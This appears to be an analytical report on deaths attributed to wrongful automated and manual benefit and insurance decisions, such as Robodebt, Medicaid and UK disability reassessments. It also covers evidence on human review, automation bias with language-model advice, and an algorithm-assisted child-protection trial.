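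The list and the experiment only partly support each other. The experiment shows that the checks took food away from some eligible families, but it didn't measure deaths. Activists compiled the list of deaths from news reports and visits to families, often without a medical examination, and it can't show how many of the people would have survived with their rations. Malaria and hunger can also both contribute to the same death, because a malnourished child is less likely to survive an infection. In Santoshi's case, the immediate problem was an official rule rather than the fingerprint machine, because the rule had removed her family from the ration list before anyone could scan a finger.

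### Medicaid work requirements

American states are preparing to use data matching to decide who keeps Medicaid. A federal law of July 2025 introduced a work requirement for many adults aged 19 to 64, mainly those who qualify through the programme's expansion to people on low incomes. Each month they must work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours, or earn at least $580. Parents of young children and people who are "medically frail" are among those exempt. States must start by 1 January 2027, but the federal government can give some of them until the end of 2028.

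States must first try to use data they already have, such as payroll records, to confirm that people qualify. If they can't, they send a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove that they meet the requirement or are exempt. Data matching protects the people it correctly identifies by sparing them this paperwork. The people at risk are those whose eligibility doesn't show up in the data, such as a cleaner paid in cash or a new applicant whose illness doesn't yet appear in any medical claims.

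Robodebt's timing problem could also recur, because many American wage records give earnings for a three-month period. Suppose a woman earns nothing in January and February and $900 in March, which is enough to meet the requirement for March. A state that divided her quarterly earnings by three would credit her with only $300 for March and ask her for proof. The same method could also credit people with earnings in months when they had none. States can avoid such errors by using monthly payroll data where it exists and by not treating a missing record as evidence that somebody isn't working.

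Arkansas tried a work requirement for Medicaid in 2018. The state used data to exempt about two-thirds of the people covered, but the rest had to report their activities, at first only through a website that closed every night. About 18,000 people lost their insurance before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed residents and found no increase in employment. They estimated that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

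The same researchers later surveyed people who had lost Medicaid in Arkansas and found that 56% had delayed care because of the cost and 64% had delayed taking medicine. A missed match can therefore endanger people in the same way as an insurer's refusal, except that it removes cover for every treatment at once. Someone with diabetes might first learn that the state's records were incomplete when a pharmacist asks for the full price of insulin.

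## Estimating and attributing deaths

When someone dies after an adverse decision, a critic might make any of three claims. The first is that the death came after the decision, which an agency can check by comparing two dates. The second is that the decision caused that person's death. Showing this requires evidence about the person, such as medical records, messages and accounts from people who knew them. The third is that decisions of this kind raise the death rate among the people who receive them. Researchers can show this without explaining any single death, but they need a good estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

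A study can show that a policy killed hundreds of people without identifying any of them, but a policy that kills a few people may not measurably change the death rate.

Agencies may not collect the evidence needed for either kind of causal claim. An Australian senator asked how often the benefits agency's systems had detected a possible link between a death and a refused payment, a cancelled payment or a debt. Services Australia's *Question on notice no. 4* (2025) answers "Nil" and explains that the agency's computer system doesn't collect causes of death, so the answer isn't evidence that no such links exist.

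### The 2,030 deaths after Robodebt letters

Social media posts have claimed that Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false debts by averaging people's yearly income, killed more than 2,000 people. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traced the figure to data that the Department of Human Services gave a senator in 2018. Between July 2016 and October 2018, the department sent about 925,000 letters telling people that their declared income didn't match their tax records. It reported that 2,030 people had died after receiving one. Of these, it had classed 663 as vulnerable, for example because of homelessness, domestic violence or mental illness, and 812 had later received a debt notice. The department didn't record their causes of death.

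To judge whether 2,030 is a lot, we need a death rate. The period lasted 28 months. If each person got one letter and the department sent the letters at a steady pace, an average of 14 months passed between a letter and the end of the count. In person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for a year, this gives

925,000 × 14 ÷ 12 ≈ 1,079,000 person-years

2,030 ÷ 1,079,000 ≈ 1.9 deaths per 1,000 person-years.

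Both assumptions are rough. The department may have sent some people a letter for each of several tax years, and it may have sent more letters early in the period than late.

| Assumption | Person-years | Deaths per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| One letter each, sent evenly | 1,079,000 | 1.9 |
| One letter each, mostly sent early, so 18 months' average follow-up | 1,388,000 | 1.5 |
| An average of 1.25 letters each, with 14 months' follow-up | 863,000 | 2.4 |

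*Deaths, Australia, 2017* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2018) reports fewer than 1 death per 1,000 people a year in every age group from 5 to 34. The *Death Report*, a summary of Australian statistics by the will-writing firm Willed, gives higher rates for older people, with 1.7 per 1,000 at ages 45 to 49 and 3.9 at ages 55 to 59. A rate of 1.9 per 1,000 would therefore be normal for people in their late forties but high for people in their twenties.

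Many of the recipients were probably young. Nature Trail's blog post *Centrelink’s Robodebt computer scam (2016-2018) intimidated 2030 vulnerable Australians to suicide* reports that 429 of the people who died were under 35, though it has no basis for treating all the deaths as suicides. If that figure is right, and young recipients died at less than 1 per 1,000 a year like other Australians their age, 429 deaths would require more than 429,000 person-years, about 40% of the total. So either at least 40% of the recipients were under 35, or the young ones died at an unusually high rate.

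A high death rate among Robodebt's targets wouldn't be surprising even without the scheme. Martinich's *Welfare recipients face increased death rate* reports that between 2012 and 2022, people of working age on income support died at more than nine times the rate of people outside the welfare system. Many recipients get a disability payment because they are seriously ill. Robodebt's targets had earned wages at some point, so they were probably healthier than the average person on income support, but they may well have been less healthy than the average Australian. The right baseline is somewhere between the death rates of those two groups, which is a very wide range.

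### How a rise in suicides could be hidden

Even a large increase in suicides could be hard to detect in a count of all deaths. In 2015–16 there were 15 suicides per 100,000 people in Australia's most disadvantaged group and 9 in its least disadvantaged, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At a rate of 12 per 100,000, we would expect about 130 suicides in 1,079,000 person-years. If the letters had doubled that rate, they would have caused about 130 more deaths, or about 6% of the 2,030 deaths.

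A small mistake about the recipients' ages could hide an increase of that size. Between the late forties and the late fifties, the official death rate rises by almost 9% for each year of age. An analyst who assumed that the recipients were nine months older or younger than they were could therefore miss a doubling of suicides, or see one that never happened.

The estimate of 130 expected suicides may also be much too low. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Supporting people who experience socioeconomic disadvantage* shows that in 2019 the suicide rate among men on unemployment payments was 2.8 times the rate among Australian men generally, and the rate among women on these payments was 3.3 times the rate among Australian women generally. If the recipients' rate was three times the 12 per 100,000 assumed above, the expected number would be about 390. Doubling that number would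 add about 19% to all deaths, but the uncertainty about how many people got letters, and when, is larger than that.

So the count neither proves nor rules out that Robodebt caused deaths. Jane Pirkis, director of the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that there were about 6,500 suicides in Australia over the period, and that Robodebt was unlikely to have caused nearly a third of them. But she didn't doubt that it had led to some.

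Comparing the 812 people who died after a debt notice with the others wouldn't settle the matter either. People who died soon after the first letter didn't live long enough to get a debt notice, so those who got one would look healthier at first.

Researchers may be able to estimate how many suicides Robodebt caused, even though they couldn't reliably list the individual cases. The commission was more pessimistic, and thought it "difficult to see" how anyone could reliably gather figures. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare has already linked benefit records to causes of death for 2011 to 2021. If the government added the dates of the Robodebt letters, researchers could compare people who received one early with similar people who received one later. A rise in suicides from 130 to 260 would be obvious if they could separate suicides from other deaths and if the order in which the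 department sent the letters was unrelated to recipients' health.

Smaller counts are even harder to interpret. In *Ten dead after welfare glitch ignored by government*, Morton reported in February 2025 that ten Australians had died after their payments were wrongly stopped under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of penalties for unemployed people. One software fault in the system had affected about 1,300 people. If all ten deaths were among them, and the count came an average of about four years after each person's first penalty, the death rate would again be about 1.9 per 1,000 person-years. But with only ten deaths, chance matters a great deal, and the expected number at the same underlying risk could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18. Investigating each death makes more sense. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office said it might refer matters to other authorities, but Services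 Australia did not say whether the people had died by suicide or from the effects of destitution.

### What the Royal Commission found about suicides

The Royal Commission examined individual deaths and reached a much firmer conclusion than the count supports. According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two of the people were Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22, whose mothers testified. The commission described the third death more cautiously, as one that "appears to have resulted" from a letter in 2017.

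An inquiry can examine more than timing, as the evidence about Cauzzo shows. He was told by letter to call the department by 2 June 2016. He then told his mother that he had a A$10,000 debt, and she testified that he was extremely stressed and frightened by his suicidal thoughts, according to the Institute of Community Directors Australia. She learned only after he died, in January 2017, that he had made an earlier suicide attempt after receiving the letters.

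This is persuasive because he had talked about the debt while he was alive. Relatives looking for an explanation after a suicide may settle on the wrong one, but messages or medical notes from the time can confirm that such a conversation took place. This evidence can't prove that someone would have lived without the debt, but it can show that the debt probably contributed.

The government's own reviews of these deaths achieved much less. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the commission's finding that officials may have reviewed each case but never treated the deaths as a reason to examine the scheme itself. The minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The commission found this claim wrong and the letter misleading. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least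 two suicides in which the family had named the scheme as a factor.

Tudge denied being indifferent. He said it was standard practice to investigate every suicide linked to the benefits agency, and that its social workers dealt with about 5,000 referrals a year for people at risk. The number of referrals is relevant because an agency with so many vulnerable clients will see some suicides whatever it does. But it is also a good reason to be careful before sending those clients hundreds of thousands of unexpected demands. If officials only check whether staff followed the procedure, they can clear case after case while the procedure itself causes the harm.

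### Coroners and internal reviews in Britain

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates sudden or unexplained deaths. The coroner decides who died and how, when and where, usually on the balance of probabilities, but can't decide whether anyone is legally liable. If the evidence suggests that somebody could act to prevent similar deaths, the coroner sends them a report.

Stevens's *Holes in the safety net* reviews several deaths of people whose benefits the Department for Work and Pensions had stopped or was reassessing. In Philippa Day's case, the coroner reported that the administration of her benefits was the predominant factor in the act that led to her death, which is about as strong a finding of individual causation as a coroner can make. Her psychiatric nurse had warned the department about the risk.

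Errol Graham starved to death after the department stopped his benefit because he had missed an assessment. Officials had followed their safeguarding guidance by trying to visit him first. The coroner said the safety net around vulnerable people like him "had holes within it", but sent no report on preventing future deaths because the department had promised to review its procedures. Investigators who looked only for breaches of the rules might have found nothing wrong with the decision to stop his benefit.

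Jodey Whiting's case shows how much the attribution of a death depends on the evidence an investigator considers. She died by suicide in 2017 after the department stopped her benefit for missing an assessment. The coroner at her first inquest found no fault with the department. An independent examiner of complaints later concluded that the department had made significant errors. It had reportedly failed to pass on her request for a home assessment, contact her GP or consider her mental illness. The Court of Appeal ordered a second inquest, and in 2025 the coroner found that the mistaken withdrawal of her benefits had contributed to her death.

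The department also runs its own "internal process reviews" after some deaths and serious incidents. The National Audit Office found that the 69 reviews since 2014–15 were unlikely to cover all the cases the department could have investigated. Stevens adds that the department had neither tracked whether anyone acted on the recommendations nor looked for themes across cases. It has since set up a panel to look for such themes. Because 69 is a count of reviews, the number of deaths caused by benefit decisions could be higher or lower.

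Officials rather than software seem to have made the important decisions in these British cases. The cases are good evidence that stopping somebody's benefit can contribute to their death, but not that automation makes such deaths more common.

### Medicaid and death rates

The best population evidence concerns American health insurance. In 2014 some states opened Medicaid to nearly all low-income adults, while others refused. Researchers can compare how death rates changed in the two groups of states. If the rates moved in parallel before 2014 and diverged afterwards, the expansion is a likely reason.

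Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2019), in *Medicaid and Mortality*, linked survey answers from about 566,000 people to records of Medicaid enrolment and deaths. These people were aged 55 to 64 in 2014 and had low incomes or little schooling. Before the expansion, death rates had followed similar trends in states that expanded Medicaid and states that did not. Afterwards, the yearly risk of death in the expansion states fell by 0.132 percentage points relative to the others, about 8% of the expected 1.63%.

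The effect grew from 0.089 points in the first year to 0.208 in the fourth, though the fourth-year estimate was compatible with anything from about 0.05 to 0.37. Several checks support the conclusion that Medicaid was the cause. Death rates didn't diverge among people already 65 or older, who had their own public insurance. In a smaller sample with recorded causes of death, deaths from disease fell but deaths from external causes such as car accidents did not.

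Wyse and Meyer (2023), in *Saved by Medicaid*, used a far larger sample of 37 million low-income adults who were 19 to 59 in 2010. They registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't try many methods and publish the most striking result. Expansion raised Medicaid enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut deaths by 2.5% (95% confidence interval 0.43% to 4.4%). They estimate that expansion saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022, and that the remaining states could have saved another 12,800 by expanding in 2014.

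If the whole benefit went to people who newly enrolled, we can estimate the effect on each of them by dividing the fall in deaths by the rise in enrolment:

Wyse and Meyer: 2.5% ÷ 0.12 ≈ 21%

Miller and colleagues: 8.1% ÷ 0.128 ≈ 63%.

It is hard to believe that insurance cuts anyone's risk of death by 63%. The figure would be more plausible if the people who enrolled were much sicker than others in the sample. They may have been, since people often sign up when they fall ill. The smaller estimate is more credible for adults in general. Wyse and Meyer note that their confidence intervals exclude the large effects that the main earlier studies reported.

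The best experimental evidence comes from a study by Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin of letters sent by the US tax authority. It wrote to 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured, explaining how to get insurance, and left out a randomly chosen group. People who received a letter were more likely to enrol, and fewer of the previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64 died. The letters prevented an estimated one death for every 1,648 people in that age group over two years. Miller and colleagues report that each additional month of insurance lowered the risk of death over those two years by about 0.18 percentage points. Random selection makes this strong evidence that insurance reduced deaths, but the estimate's confidence interval was wide, and the letters had no detectable effect on deaths among people under 45.

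### Studies that found no effect on deaths

Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, so researchers could compare winners with losers. They found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Their best estimate was a 16% reduction in deaths from Medicaid over 16 months, but the confidence interval included large changes in either direction. An earlier experiment gave some newly disabled people Medicare immediately instead of after two years. Researchers found no fall in deaths over three years, but the experiment was too small to detect a realistic one.

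Studies of whole populations have produced different results. Miller and colleagues list one that detected no effect of the 2014 expansion on deaths, one that found a 1.2% fall among people aged 55 to 64, and one that found a 3.6% fall among adults aged 20 to 64. Effects are hard to measure partly because most people in such data didn't gain insurance. If only 1 in 100 people gained it and their risk of death fell by 21%, the death rate of the whole population would fall by about 0.2%. Ordinary variation between states could easily hide a change that small, or produce a much larger false effect.

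These results are weak evidence that Medicaid doesn't save lives, because most of the studies couldn't have detected a plausible benefit. But they are a good reason not to rely on the largest positive estimates. The Mercatus Center's *If Medicaid Expansion Saves Lives, We Still Don't Know How* calls Miller and colleagues' work likely one of the best analyses of health insurance and health, but warns that it is easy to misinterpret.

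### Drug costs, reassessments and income

The Medicaid studies mostly measure what happens when people gain coverage, but a wrongful decision usually takes help away. *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, by Amitabh Chandra, Evan Flack and Ziad Obermeyer (2024), is closer to that situation. It studies people in Medicare's drug benefit, which they join when they turn 65. In the years studied, plans paid most of a person's drug costs up to a yearly limit. The limit was the same whether someone joined in February or September, so people with birthdays early in the year had less coverage for each month.

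Birth month is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. For every $100 less in monthly budget, people bought fewer drugs and their monthly risk of death rose by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9%. That is about one extra death a month for every 6,100 people. Patients at high risk of heart attacks cut back more than others on the drugs that would have helped them most. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 544 similar populations without this quirk, about 1 in 45 of the results was as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

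Another study, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 2025, followed people who had lost Medicaid and were also due to lose help with drug costs. Those who lost the help sooner had a higher death rate. Tradeoffs' *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly* (2025) describes this study and the paper by Wyse and Meyer as strong evidence that Medicaid saves lives.

The best-known estimate for welfare benefits comes from *First, do no harm* by Ben Barr and colleagues (2016). Between 2010 and 2013, the British government reassessed about a million people who received disability benefits. Barr and colleagues compared 149 areas of England that carried out the reassessments at different rates. They found about 6 more suicides than expected for every 10,000 people reassessed (95% confidence interval 2 to 9), or about 590 more across England.

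This is weaker evidence than the insurance studies because it compares areas rather than people, so it can't show that the people who died had been reassessed. Areas with many disability claimants also tend to be poor, and the recession may have hit them harder in ways that the researchers' adjustment for local economic conditions missed. The Department for Work and Pensions rejected the study as misleading and pointed to the researchers' own caution about cause and effect. Still, coroners' findings in individual cases make a link between reassessment and suicide plausible, even if the estimate of 590 is too high.

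The evidence that more money improves health is mixed. *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) reports a trial that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Stress fell and food security improved at first, but these gains faded, and physical health didn't improve measurably. The participants were mostly young adults, and the trial was far too small to measure an effect on deaths. It is also weak evidence about what happens when someone suddenly loses their whole income, which is a very different change from gaining $1,000 a month.

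Australian figures show how hard it is to draw conclusions from simple trends. Between 2019 and 2020 the government raised unemployment payments substantially, and the suicide rate among recipients fell by 37.4%. But the pandemic brought many people onto the payments who had recently had jobs and were probably at lower risk. The number of suicides among people who had received a payment in the previous 12 months rose from 651 to 752. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare says it can't determine from its analysis why the rate fell.

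### Applying population results to one death

Suppose that insurance lowers the risk of death by 21%, as Wyse and Meyer estimate, and that losing it has the opposite effect. People who lose it would then be about 27% more likely to die, because 1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27. Of every 127 deaths among them, about 27 would not have happened in the same period if they had kept their insurance.

If this is all we know, the chance that losing insurance caused any particular death is 27 in 127, or 21%. A test that counts only deaths *probably* caused by losing insurance would therefore miss all 27, just as such a test can miss deaths from delayed treatment. The decision would have to double the risk of death for the statistics alone to put the chance at 50%.

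Evidence about a person can completely change how likely it is that losing insurance contributed to their death. If a woman with type 1 diabetes lost her insurance, could no longer afford insulin and died of ketoacidosis a week later, the loss almost certainly contributed. If she died in a car accident, the loss probably had nothing to do with it. Coroners and courts need such details, but a government deciding whether to change a policy can act on good evidence of 27 avoidable deaths without knowing whose they were.

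### From lost insurance to deaths caused by automation

To estimate how many deaths automation causes, we have to compare the deaths that follow wrongful decisions made using software with those that would have occurred without it. A study showing that people died because they lost insurance or income doesn't show that automation caused their deaths, because staff also make wrongful decisions. Staff reassessed disabled people in England, and they refused insurance claims long before software was common.

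In an example with invented figures, a state checks who still qualifies for Medicaid, and people with insurance have a 0.4% risk of dying each year. With the 21% effect, losing insurance raises this risk to about 0.5%, which means about one more death for every 1,000 people who wrongly lose coverage for a year.

| Who makes the decisions | People checked | Wrongly removed | People wrongly removed | Additional deaths a year |
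|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 500,000 | 4% | 20,000 | 20 |
| Staff, checking everyone | 500,000 | 3% | 15,000 | 15 |
| Staff, checking as many as they can | 50,000 | 3% | 1,500 | 1.5 |

The software's decisions lead to 20 deaths. If staff would otherwise have checked everyone, their mistakes would have caused 15 deaths, so automation is responsible for only 5. If the state could only have afforded to check a tenth as many people by hand, staff would have caused 1.5 deaths, so automation is responsible for 18.5. If staff would have checked everyone with a higher error rate of 5%, they would have caused 25 deaths, so the software would have saved 5 lives.

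It seems right to compare Robodebt with a smaller manual scheme, since the government probably wouldn't have hired enough people to send 925,000 letters and check every reply. Most of the harm from false debts would then count as an effect of automation, even though the faulty rule didn't depend on a computer. For an insurer that already reviewed every request by hand, it makes more sense to compare the error rates of software and staff on the same requests.

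The comparison should also include how long mistakes last. If staff notice a wrongful removal within a month but the automated system takes a year to do so, the system could cause more deaths even with a lower error rate. But some people who lose Medicaid by mistake can get it back when they become seriously ill. During the years that Miller and colleagues studied, hospitals could enrol patients temporarily if they appeared to qualify, and Medicaid usually covered bills from up to three months before an application. These rules protect someone who breaks a leg better than someone who stops taking blood pressure tablets.

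An agency could measure much of this directly. It could give the same random sample of cases to the software and to experienced staff, without showing either the other's decisions, and ask independent experts to judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Better still, it could introduce the software in randomly chosen offices first, as Jharkhand did with fingerprint checks for food rations, and compare wrongful decisions, hospital admissions and deaths between offices with and without it. Deaths would probably be too rare to compare reliably unless the trial was very large, but even a smaller trial could show fairly quickly whether more people were wrongly losing their insurance or income.

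## Human review of automated decisions

The usual safeguard against harmful automated decisions is to have a person check them. An organisation can check every adverse decision before it takes effect, as Medicare's WISeR pilot does by requiring a clinician to make each final refusal. It can instead check a sample of decisions, or review only those that people appeal.

Checking every decision gives the most protection but takes the most staff time. Checking a sample shows how often the system goes wrong but corrects few of the errors. Reviewing only appealed decisions limits the work to disputed cases, but misses people who are too ill to appeal or don't realise that the decision was wrong.

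*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of oversight according to what is at stake. People would approve a system before anyone uses it, monitor it while it runs, and decide individual cases themselves when a lot of money is involved or the person affected is vulnerable. Supervising the system as a whole is inexpensive, but supervisors learn about harm to individuals late.

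### How many errors review leaves uncorrected

Take an invented example in which an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions and 5% of them are wrong:

wrong decisions: 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000

left by a reviewer who catches 90%: 5,000 × 0.10 = 500

left by a reviewer who catches 20%: 5,000 × 0.80 = 4,000.

In both cases the agency can truthfully say that a human checks every decision, but the second reviewer wrongly leaves eight times as many people without help as the first.

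The timing of the review also affects how long wrongly affected people go without help. The table shows this for the first 60 days in person-days, where one person-day is one person without help for one day. The figures are based on the assumptions that people keep their payments during an early review and that a later review corrects nothing until day 60. The figures for appeals use approximate rates from Medicare Advantage, where patients or their doctors appeal 12% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals.

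| Type of review | Errors left after review | Person-days without help in the first 60 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every decision, in advance, catching 90% of errors | 500 | 30,000 |
| Every decision, in advance, catching 20% | 4,000 | 240,000 |
| Every decision, after 60 days, catching 90% | 500 | 300,000 |
| Appeals only, decided after 60 days | 4,520 | 300,000 |
| Random sample of 1,000, after 60 days, catching 90% | 4,955 | 300,000 |

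Over those 60 days, a careless review done in advance protects people more than a careful one done late. If a woman goes into hospital on day 20 because she couldn't afford insulin, a reversal on day 60 can't prevent her hospital stay.

Early review works less well for medical treatment because patients have to wait for care during the review. An insurer can reduce the danger by reviewing urgent requests within hours, or by paying for treatment until the review is complete.

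Reviewing a sample of 1,000 decisions directly corrects only about 45 errors, but it can lead to many more corrections. If most of the 45 come from the same misread payslip format, the agency can search its records for everyone else with that kind of payslip.

Agencies can't judge reviewers by how often those reviewers overturn decisions. If a reviewer overturns 1,000 of 100,000 decisions, the system may have made 5,000 errors, most of which the reviewer missed, or only 1,000, all of which the reviewer caught. To find out which, the agency could slip cases with known errors into the reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches.

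Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they did this to 2% of the 95,000 correct decisions in the example, 1,900 people would receive money or treatment that the rules don't allow. This is usually less dangerous than a wrongful refusal, though an unnecessary operation can injure someone.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time. Reviewing 100,000 decisions for ten minutes each takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for ten people. If an agency employs only one person to do it in that year, the reviewer has about a minute per case. Doctors using Cigna's PxDx system allegedly spent about a second on each case.

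Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. If a program has recorded the wrong income, its summary of the case may look consistent, and only a payslip or a phone call will reveal the mistake. Hiding the model's score from reviewers can also help. British staff who check requests for Universal Credit advances don't see it, so it can't sway them.

Competent reviewers know the relevant medicine or law and which questions to ask. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the law required staff to check both whether people had a reasonable excuse and whether it was appropriate to cancel their payments, but staff checked only for a reasonable excuse.

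A reviewer who spots an error must have the authority to correct it. Nurses in Arkansas couldn't add hours of care when the state's algorithm gave a disabled person too few. Reviewers must also be able to disagree without being punished. UnitedHealth's managers allegedly disciplined staff who departed too far from the nH Predict program's estimates. Even without threats, a busy reviewer will tend to approve decisions if approving takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of justification.

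### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation. It also reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

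These figures may not apply to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the product and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases. A more accurate product would give radiologists fewer wrong suggestions to catch, but also less reason to stay alert.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap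 was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead trained doctors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps. It also doesn't show how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than they would have done alone. Part of the gap between the groups probably arose because the second group missed out on three pieces of good advice.

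Advice can improve doctors' average accuracy while still leading some of them into errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

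Other studies have found less harm. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made a diagnosis worse by adopting wrong AI advice in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That share depends on both how often the AI was wrong and how often pathologists accepted its errors, so it can't be compared directly with results from experiments in which researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

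*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test wouldn't detect an occasional copied error.

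### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

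Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The other two formats produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant. When the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other formats.

It isn't clear that the reasoning itself helped, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The advantage of seeing the reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The advantage remained when they used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes.

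In an earlier and more discouraging experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI models (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The advice made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several such studies.

Citations can have both effects. In the dermatology study, the doctors judged whether each citation supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and a doctor who already found the model's answer plausible may have been more likely to judge that the citations supported it.

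A warning about the reliability of the advice may work better than an explanation. In another trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method may work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, because the other models might make the same mistakes.

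### Wrongly ignoring correct advice

Rejecting correct advice, sometimes called algorithm aversion, is the opposite of automation bias. In the dermatology study, doctors who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt the model's correct one in 61 of 171 decisions. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners made a wrong diagnosis after disregarding a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*.

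Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could replace one kind of error with another. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 assessments in which clinicians first disagreed with the AI. They were right 96% of the time when they then accepted its advice, but only 32% of the time when they rejected it.

Adding a human reviewer may not help if the software is more accurate than the reviewer. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors working with AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of this kind have used written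 cases or structured tasks. With a written case, the software can read everything the doctor can, but reviewers have more to contribute when they know something the software doesn't.

### The child-protection experiment

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five child-protection workers met every weekday to read new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They could investigate only about 30% of reports. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested whether an algorithm would help them choose.

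The algorithm used a family's past contact with social services to predict whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20. In a trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly selected which households' scores the teams could see. The teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

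The researchers then measured harm using hospital records. Their main index combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. The share of children with extremely high levels of harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

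Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, but this result was statistically weaker (p = 0.068). The study found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or authorities removed them from home. The study is reasonably good evidence that the algorithm reduced harm, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The workers became better at choosing whom to investigate among children with similar scores. They investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it wasn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also later suffered less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

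When teams could see a score, their meeting notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". Because the score summarised the family's history, workers may have had more attention for what had changed, which could explain why the scores helped. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

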